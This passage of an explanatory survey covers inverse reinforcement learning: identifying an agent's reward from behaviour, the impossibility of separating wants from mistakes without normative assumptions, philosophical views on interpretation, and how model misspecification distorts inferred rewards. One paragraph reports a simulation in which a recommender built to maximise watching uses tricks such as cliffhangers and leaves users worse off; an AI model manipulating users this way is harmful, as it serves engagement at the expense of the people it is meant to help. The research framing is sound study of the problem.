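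Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serial fiction and decide whether to pay for the next episode. The anchor is giving up on the story, which Lee and colleagues assume has a reward of zero and leads to no further choices. This let them separate the pleasure of reading an episode from the hope that later ones will be better. They used the inferred rewards to simulate other prices, and found that making weaker episodes free could increase later purchases by readers who were willing to pay a lot. This finding depends on the assumption that readers don't feel relieved or guilty when they give up.

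Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out a liking for left turns. The adversarial method that helped the simulated "ant" crawl on two legs makes this assumption. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly, the network has learned only the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. These can be split unambiguously into a reward and a potential only if rewards depend on the state alone, each action's result is certain, and the states are well connected.

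### Watching in more than one environment

The observer can make fewer assumptions by also watching the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The long-run values differ between the environments but the rewards are the same, so comparing the two policies cancels the rewards. In the 100-square grid, this comparison gives 400 equations for 200 unknown long-run values.

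Suppose the rat goes to the food on 90% of trials from the south and 80% from the north. From the south, the pull of the food and any liking for left turns favour the same choice, and their sum is log 9 = 2.20. From the north they favour opposite choices, and their difference is log 4 = 1.39. The pull of the food is therefore 1.79 and the liking for left turns is 0.41, so this rat mainly wants the food but slightly prefers turning left. Allowing for the one-step delay, the food is worth about 2.0.

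Neither set of trials can show whether the rat also enjoys being at the junction, because it passes through the junction on every trial, whichever side it comes from. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition for this kind of ambiguity. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in exactly the same way, the two environments can't reveal whether that change is part of the real reward. This matters only if the rat can later choose whether to visit the junction.

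The environments also have to differ enough. Suppose that instead of moving the stem, the experimenter adds trapdoors that send the rat to the wrong arm 5% of the time. In theory this second maze can separate the food from the turn, but the predictions for the two mazes are very similar. After 100 trials in each maze, the standard error for the value of the food would be about 5, compared with 0.26 if the experimenter had moved the stem. Cao and colleagues warn of this problem, in which small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

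Changing how much the agent cares about the future can also help distinguish between possible goals. An impatient rat with γ = 0.5 that wants the food would turn left on only 77% of trials, while an equally impatient rat that likes turning left would still do so on 90%. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. A deadline has a similar effect, because an agent on its last move has little future to consider. Cao and colleagues show that the change in an agent's behaviour as a known deadline approaches can identify its reward up to a constant. This requires that the rewards don't change over time, that the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent, and that the agent can reach every state and has enough different ways of dividing its time among them.

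All of these methods assume that the agent wants the same things in both conditions. But a rat that has just been through a trapdoor may care more about safety than it did before, and two rats with different patience may also have different tastes. The proof by Cao and colleagues offers a partial check, because it covers the case where no single reward fits both policies. An observer who finds that none fits knows that one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

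### Choosing what to watch

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, the observer should choose environments that reveal as much as possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this. The observer first watches the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

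They tested the method on sets of 100 random 49-square mazes, where a simulated expert wanted to reach one of three goals and stay there. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the initial round did as well as an observer who took the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with that version. However, the mathematical guarantees apply only to the full method, and they require a longer initial round than seems necessary in practice.

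The method often selected mazes in which walls blocked all three goals. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. An observer who saw only successful trips would have less direct evidence of this.

In a separate set of simulations, Villin and colleagues tested how well inferred rewards worked in new environments. They calculated the best policy for each inferred reward in each of 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst result. When the training environments varied in how much they differed from one another, actively selecting them without the initial round gave a loss 36% lower than taking them in turn. IRL in a single environment did about a fifth worse than copying the expert's policy from a single environment, even though inferring a reward is supposed to help in new situations.

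These tests favour the method because the simulated expert was exactly Boltzmann-rational, the observer knew β, and the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues prove that if the expert is less rational than the observer assumes, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error that depends on how much less rational it is. Biologists can't reset a forest 100 times, though they can move the walls of a maze in a laboratory.

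Sometimes the observer has demonstrations from only one place, such as drivers on a test track, but needs to act in another, such as city streets. If the observer infers the reward from the track and then plans for the streets as if that reward were correct, any error in the first step carries into the second. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems together. They prove that this removes the direct effect of small errors in the first step, although errors from limited data remain, and their tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment support the theory. The observer still has to fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. If that choice is wrong, the method gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

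### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the observer has known what the rat believes. Without that knowledge, the observer can't work out from the rat's behaviour how much it values the food. If the rat is certain that the food is in the west arm, the food is worth 2.44 to it. If it thinks there is a 75% chance of this and a 25% chance that the food is in the east arm, the food must be worth 4.88 to produce the same behaviour, because a stronger desire makes up for a weaker belief, as with the student and the food trucks.

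Beliefs about where actions lead add far more unknowns than rewards do. In the 100-square grid, each of the 400 combinations of square and move could lead to any of the 100 squares, which adds 39,600 unknown probabilities. Econometricians usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

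An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for professional tennis players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. It assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. Each serve can go to the receiver's left, right or body. To choose well, the server needs to know the chance that a serve to each target lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. These chances can depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went.

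Anderson and colleagues first estimated the real chances from records of past matches. If players mixed their serves as well as possible, every direction would give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise they should use the better one more. For most of the top players, the chances clearly differed. The best strategy against an opponent who didn't adapt would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend it, because a real opponent would soon learn what to expect. A small advantage on each point also adds up over a game. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

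They then looked for beliefs that would make the players' actual serves sensible, using three models of what a server tries to maximise:

- The chance of winning the *serve*. This usually failed, because players serve differently when they have a second serve in reserve. For example, they aim at the body about twice as often on second serves.
- The chance of winning the *point*, including the option of a second serve. This fitted best in most cases.
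- The chance of winning the whole *game*. This nearly always failed, because it required players to be much more pessimistic about their serves than the records justified.

They concluded that players choose nearly as well as possible given what they believe, but have mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

This is probably as close as real life comes to a known reward, but the inferred beliefs still depend on whether the server is trying to win the point or the game. The best serve is often the same for both aims, but not always, because a serve can affect how well later ones work. Players also care about things that the rules of tennis don't cover. Someone who avoided a certain serve to protect a sore shoulder would seem, in this analysis, to underestimate how well that serve works.

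### Predictions that don't depend on the choice

An observer can sometimes predict behaviour without knowing which of the fitting rewards is right. Suppose the experimenter adds a mild shock in the west arm, which lowers the rat's reward there by 1. Every reward in the table then predicts that the rat will turn left from the south on 79% of trials. The shaping terms cancel regardless of the reward they are added to, so they still cancel after the same known change to every candidate.

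The same is true if the experimenter removes an option, for example by shutting a door in a larger maze. All the rewards that fit the rat's behaviour predict the same new route, provided the observer has seen how the rat chooses at every junction along it and the remaining actions lead where they did before. Even the log-probability reward makes the right prediction. The predictions can differ only if an action starts to lead somewhere else or the agent's patience changes.

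In economists' models, some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the data fit more than one reward, according to Rawat and Rust's account of Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026). An economist might therefore be able to predict the effect of a new tax without knowing exactly what people want, but not the effect of a change in the situations their choices lead to.

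Observing experts in several environments can extend these predictions even if it doesn't identify the reward completely. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies experts who share a reward but act in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper proves that if the environments differ enough in a certain mathematical sense, a reward that fits all of them will also work in new ones.

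Villin and colleagues divide the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. One part comes from having too few demonstrations and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations in the old environments don't reduce it. For the rat, a thousand more trials from the south would give a very precise estimate of how often it turns left, but the observer would still need to start it from the north to find out why.

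## Can what an agent wants be separated from the mistakes it makes?

The observer knew that the rat was Boltzmann-rational and so could treat the rat's wrong turns as noise of a known kind, but nobody knows this much about how people choose.

Suppose Nora sets her alarm every evening for 6 a.m., then switches it off when it rings and goes back to sleep. On Saturday she buys running shoes. Most people would guess that she wants to get fit and that switching off the alarm is a mistake, but she may mainly want to sleep, in which case the mistakes are setting the alarm and buying the shoes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle which explanation is right, even combined with a preference for simple explanations.

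### Any want fits any behaviour

They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if the planner turns the reward function into π, that is, if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, which means everything Nora would do in every possible situation, so that the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

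Their first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy π, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives meets the requirement. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to be fit, wanting to be ill, or wanting something unrelated, such as a house full of shoes.

Potential shaping also leaves many rewards open, but in that case the observer could learn more by watching the agent in a second environment. That doesn't help here. Suppose Nora gets up and runs every morning on holiday. One observer concludes that she wants to run and that her job exhausts her. Another concludes that she has one habit for home and another for holidays, and that neither reflects what she wants. A new environment never rules out a reward, because the observer can always add another habit to the planner.

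Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate. The table lists these first, then the explanation most people would give, then its exact reverse. The numbers are rewards for what Nora does, and the alternatives (no alarm, getting up, no shoes) always have a reward of 0.

| Explanation | Setting the alarm | Sleeping in | Buying shoes | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
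|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a list, ignoring rewards | Nothing, since she wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Leave her alone |
| Contrary | −1 | −1 | −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Stop her doing all three |
| Wants to be fit | 1 | −1 | 1 | Takes the highest, except when half asleep | Get her out of bed |
| Wants to be unfit | −1 | 1 | −1 | Takes the lowest, except when half asleep | Take away the alarm and the shoes |

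All five predict exactly the same behaviour. The greedy Nora never makes a mistake, and the contrary Nora never does anything else.

### What a helper could lose

A helper who acts on the wrong row can do harm. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that the helper's policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π that the helper follows,

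$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

If R is a possible reward function, so is −R, and the best policy under −R is the worst one under R. The helper's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is at least half that difference.

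Suppose the helper either wakes Nora or lets her sleep, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. Always waking her and never waking her both risk a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever choice is right, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

This bound is for the worst case, however unlikely that case is. Someone who was 99% sure that Nora wanted to get up would expect a regret of only 0.02 from waking her. But her behaviour can't justify that confidence, so they would need some other reason for it.

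### Would the simplest explanation do?

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. An observer might hope that it would also rule out the silly explanations of Nora's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Feeding a reward function to a planner produces the behaviour and takes about a line of code, so no pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Conversely, a few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a degenerate pair. In the greedy pair, the reward function runs the behaviour program and gives 1 to whatever action comes out, and the planner is a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate explanations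 are therefore always close to the shortest possible. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so it barely changes the length.

To finish the argument, they need the sensible explanation to be a good deal longer than this minimum. They have no proof of that, and call it a conjecture. They give three reasons for believing it:

- A full account of someone's mistakes contains a huge amount of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and affected it more for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include the size of every such effect.
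- People disagree about what a mistake is. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of Nora's mistakes would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it.
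- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes for a very long time, and haven't found one.

Neither the theorem about planners nor the regret bound needs assumptions about simplicity, but the results about the degenerate and reversed explanations depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account of Nora is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Mathematicians have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions described above add no more than some small amount, c, to the length of an account. This makes the proofs very short, because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. The definition is still fair, since ordinary programming languages can find a maximum or change a sign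 in very little code.

They also considered other versions of the razor. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the fixed-habits explanation, which runs about as fast as the behaviour program. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow a mixture of them, such as fixed habits on weekdays and greed at weekends.

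### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor might be enough after all. One of Kokotajlo's objections is that the argument against the razor would also discredit physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead suppose that the universe began empty and its laws list everything that ever happens, or that the initial conditions include all of history and the laws do nothing. Those theories are also close to the minimum length, but most people still trust the razor in physics.

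Kokotajlo's other objection is that the reasons given for the conjecture show only that the sensible explanation is complicated, and human behaviour is complicated too. To support the conjecture, they would have to show that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program may itself work by representing what Nora wants and how she goes wrong, in which case the greedy explanation would be the sensible one with something added.

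Even a little wrapping could matter, because in the standard form of the razor each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability. An extra 20 bits would make the greedy explanation about a million times less likely, even if it were still almost the simplest. But switching programming languages could easily change the lengths by more than 20 bits.

Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to find out what would happen in every situation. The equivalent for Nora is her policy, and splitting it into wants and mistakes is a further task. A physicist with unlimited data and intelligence could finish the job, but someone who knew everything Nora would ever do would still have to decide whether to wake her. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar contrast with Dennett's intentional stance, since somebody who wants to satisfy people's preferences is trying to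 do more than predict their behaviour. All five rows of the table are equally good for prediction alone.

Kokotajlo seems to be right that the conjecture is unproved. But for the razor to be sufficient, the shortest program would need a part that corresponds to Nora's wants, and the observer would have to recognise it. Kokotajlo also suspects that the razor is insufficient, and expects a mature theory of the mind to have many components, with people disputing which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. Suppose one component makes long-term plans and another pulls Nora towards warmth and rest. Somebody has to decide whether that pull is one of her wants or interferes with them, and the program's length doesn't help them decide. Length also gives little reason to prefer an explanation to its reverse, since a programming language could make either one slightly shorter.

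### What else could the observer assume?

People do judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labelled examples that people give to a learning program. One such assumption is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most of these assumptions seem too obvious to state, and Gorman and Armstrong think that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

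Researchers most often assume that people are *nearly rational*. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what this assumption adds when an agent is still learning and its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer who knows only that this shortfall shrinks can identify the agent's favourite action in each state, but nothing more about its preferences. If the observer can also assume Boltzmann rationality, a form of near-rationality, they can estimate the agent's rewards, with an error that depends on how often the agent visited each state.

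An observer who assumes that an agent is nearly rational will mistake any regular error for a preference. Nora sleeps in every day, so the observer would conclude that she prefers sleeping to running. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a detailed mathematical answer to how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

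An observer could instead rely on *agreement about mistakes*. Hardly anyone would defend paying more for chocolate because of a social security number, while paying more for nicer chocolate seems reasonable. A planner that got such cases right might also be right about others. This approach helps least where people disagree, as they might well about Nora. After her running shoes had gone unused for a year, some of her friends would say that she simply prefers to stay in bed.

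*Stated preferences* don't solve the problem, because talking is behaviour too. If Nora says that she wishes she had got up, the fixed-habits explanation can include a habit of saying this. Her words are evidence about her wants only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say, and Gorman and Armstrong point out that people often don't say what they really want. Netflix began with viewers' ratings of films but found that their viewing habits were more useful to its business. Habits can mislead too. In one experiment that Gorman and Armstrong describe, some people clicked on links because they were having trouble finding what they were looking for. A website that tried to get more clicks would have made that trouble worse.

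The remaining candidate is *facts about the brain*. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she probably will. These wants are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see how her brain made the decision would know whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chance of winning, and whether it called when that chance was high or when it was low.

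This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and brains don't have labelled variables. The observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would normally be enough for a human Alice, but only because people make so many normative assumptions when they watch one another.

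### Charity

Philosophers had already met this problem in thinking about language. Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't identify the beliefs without understanding the words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another and that the simplest ones are about whatever causes them. If the speaker makes the same sound whenever a rabbit is nearby, the sound is probably about rabbits.

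In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Lewis proposes six principles, of which two apply directly to Nora. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's own Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what we think he ought to, allowing for the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.

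The fixed-habits and contrary explanations break the Rationalization Principle, because they give Nora no good reason for anything she does. The greedy explanation satisfies it perfectly, so we have to appeal to the principle of charity to rule it out, on the grounds that nobody we understand values setting an alarm and sleeping through it for their own sake.

An interpreter needs charity even when the agent is perfectly rational. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott, 2021) illustrates an argument of Lewis's with three possible worlds that neither the agent's evidence nor its actions can distinguish. The worlds might differ only in what happens in a galaxy that nobody will ever observe. The two minds below differ in the probabilities and values they assign to these worlds.

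| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Mind A: value | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Mind B: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Mind B: value | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Mind A thinks World 3 is the most likely of the three worlds and likes it best. Mind B is sure World 3 isn't real and likes it least. Because their choices depend only on the average, they will act identically all their lives, whatever they see. Lewis's solution was to favour the attitudes we would find reasonable in someone who had lived that life.

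Lewis ended the 1974 paper by saying he took it on faith that if anyone proved the known principles allowed two perfect interpretations with different beliefs or desires, this would show that some principle was still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's results fit this view quite well, with normative assumptions as the missing principles. But Lewis thought that people shared these principles as part of their ordinary ideas of belief and desire. The evidence that people disagree about what is rational makes it harder to accept that they share principles for identifying mistakes.

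In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically by considering Karl apart from others of his kind. Elliott explains that the revised theory identifies a mental state by what it typically does, so an untypical person can be in that state and act differently, which leaves room for mistakes. If the brain state that gets most people out of bed sent Nora back to sleep, that would be some reason to say that she wanted to get up and failed. The observer would still have to assume that typical people set the standard.

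There may also be no single right answer about Nora. Lewis allowed that when no interpretation fits perfectly, different compromises can be equally good, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. Davidson accepted that some choice between interpretations always remains, and compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is reassuring if the interpretations only describe the same pattern differently, but it doesn't tell a helper whether to wake Nora.

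### Why more data and computing power aren't enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from a more practical direction. He describes an "easy" version of goal inference, in which an observer with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

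Models are usually improved by making them more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Nora would switch off the alarm and go back to sleep. That is fine for an AI system that only has to match human experts. A system meant to outperform people has to keep some parts of their behaviour and discard others, and its model of their errors alone determines which. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". It can't be trained on predictive accuracy, because every row in Nora's table predicts her behaviour equally well.

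A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong shows that a program can predict people's behaviour well and still serve them badly. The program recommends one video a day, and the simulated users respond both to what they enjoy and to tricks such as cliffhangers. A version that knew everything about the users and aimed to keep them watching got them to finish about 77% of its videos. A second version, which chose the videos they would enjoy most, got them to finish 46%. But the first left users with a score of about −2.4 and the second with about +3, on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. Gorman and Armstrong built the difference between enjoyment and tricks into the simulation, so the second version could tell them apart from the start, while an observer of real viewers would have to work out the difference.

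Christiano doubts that anyone can write down a good error model for people in general. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and describing how those decisions depart from rationality is probably about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be "reproductive success", but someone hoping to help Nora needs a different answer. Cognitive science might also show that the question is not well defined.

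In narrow tasks, people are close enough to rational that a simple error model works. Christiano thinks such a model could be enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

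## What goes wrong when the observer's model of the agent is wrong?

An observer has to assume some planner, because behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. Nobody has written down a planner that matches a real person exactly, so the assumption is always partly wrong. Sometimes the error is harmless. For example, an observer who thinks the squirrel is twice as rational as it is will halve every reward but still rank the trees correctly. Other errors can reverse the observer's conclusions.

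### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain is nearer to where she started, so her walk was inefficient whether she wanted a doughnut or the café's food.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explains this walk by *hyperbolic discounting*. Alice divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is her impatience, instead of multiplying it by γ for each step of delay. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to her and lunch at the café is worth 24. The doughnut shop on her route is 5 steps away and the café is 8.

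| Where Alice is | Café | Doughnut shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24/9 = 2.7 | 10/6 = 1.7 |
| Two steps from the doughnut shop | 24/6 = 4.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| One step from the doughnut shop | 24/5 = 4.8 | 10/2 = 5.0 |

Alice sets out intending to go to the café but changes her mind at the last moment. With an ordinary discount factor, each step would raise the values of both options by the same proportion, so their order would never change.

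Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes 10 steps, the café is worth 24/11 ≈ 2.2 to her at the start, while a doughnut from the nearer branch, 4 steps away, is worth 2.0.

Their program considers many possible agents, with different preferences, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of noise, and uses Bayes' rule to choose among them. In one test it received three walks by the same person, two ending in a doughnut shop and one following Beth's route to the café. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time-inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had gone to the café by chance.

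Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The sample is too small to distinguish this from an even split, but the result suggests that many of them weren't simply counting visits. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café judged temptation to be the best explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. People without this evidence more often suggested a false belief, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer branch, or a different preference. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

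Agreement with human judges shows that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but people could be wrong too. The program also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted values, 24 and 10, as Alice's real preferences. Someone who took her preference at the shop door as the real one would say that she got what she wanted.

### Biased agents can reveal more

Nobody knows the true reward functions of real people, so it is hard to measure how much a wrong model harms inference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated agents with known rewards and gave them eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and a mistaken sense of control over chance events.

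In a set of 20 small random environments, seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues tested could make an agent reveal *more* about its reward than a rational agent did, provided the observer modelled the bias correctly. They had expected a perfectly rational agent to be the easiest to learn from. The comparison used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

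A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, some of which put more weight on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged, but left the road to overtake if the reward function put enough weight on speed. The observer first gave each reward function a probability of 25%. Watching the far-sighted driver left the probability of the true one at about 25%, while watching the short-sighted driver raised it to about 50% (taking a geometric average).

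Behaviour is evidence that an agent wants something only if the agent would have behaved differently without wanting it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about a perfectly rational agent's reward from its policy, but can determine a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward completely. For instance, someone who always takes the better of two options never shows how much better it is.

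When the observer instead treated every biased agent as Boltzmann-rational, the results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. Suppose an agent prefers a large reward farther away but always goes to a small one nearby, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice the large one. The observer expects an agent with this preference to go to the nearby reward on 20% of trips, and an agent with the opposite preference to go there on 80%. If the observer starts at even odds, each trip makes it more confident of the wrong preference, and the probability it assigns to the true one falls to 20% after one trip and 1.5% after three.

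An imperfect model can still help, though. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held even when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, discounting the future steeply and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes about the agent an observer with unlimited data can make and still infer an adequate reward. They use two standards of adequacy. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable.

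| What the observer assumes | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent really takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
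| Perfect rationality | None | None |

The result in the first row is encouraging because the agent's errors can follow almost any pattern, as long as it still takes the best action more often than any other. But many human biases break this condition. For example, a short-sighted agent may take the wrong action nearly every time.

The table also assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and an error in either can be serious. Suppose the effort of burying a nut is worth −6 to a squirrel, which eats the nut 50 steps later. Its only alternative is to rest, which is worth 0. If β = 1 and the squirrel buries the nut 90% of the time, burying must be worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 to it overall. The observer knows the value of the effort and wants to infer the value of the nut. The squirrel's real discount factor is 0.98.

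| Discount factor the observer assumes | Inferred value of the nut | Resulting value of burying, at the real discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 22.5 | +2.2 |
| 0.985 | 17.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | −1.1 |

An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.99 and later learned that the squirrel was less patient would conclude that it shouldn't bury nuts. A helper might then try to stop it.

A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this, measuring the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, for some reward functions the distance between the true and inferred rewards is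 about 0.5, which means they have almost nothing in common. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. For example, if a bet's large possible wins and losses nearly cancel, a slightly wrong probability can make a good bet look bad.

These are worst cases, and some are far-fetched. If the squirrel had to wait 400 steps for its nut, burying it would look like a mistake to an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.981, but only if the nut were worth about 26,000. Skalse and Abate say that excluding such extreme rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the observer would have to be sure of not excluding the true reward too.

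They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. With β = 1, a squirrel that prefers the hazel by 0.02 visits it 50.5% of the time, and one that prefers the oak by 0.02 visits the hazel 49.5% of the time, so squirrels with opposite preferences behave almost identically. The distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, so it counts this error as large even if neither squirrel cares much. The error could still matter, because the observer may not know β, and a squirrel that cares a great deal but is very bad at choosing would behave in the same way.

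### How close is close enough?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a bad case. Suppose a person is setting a heating dial that turns smoothly from cold to hot. The person likes the cold but feels a strong pull towards one exact setting at the hot end. The range of settings that attracts them is so narrow that they hardly ever land in it, so a model without this quirk predicts their choices almost perfectly. But if the observer has only seen them choose that setting, the observer will conclude that they like heat. Hong and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for any set of observations when actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice because the quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions that the observer saw.

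Their positive result is that the expected error in the reward is limited by the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward weights, and π* and π̃ are the person's real policy and the model's version of it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, and c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions peaks at one set of weights. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

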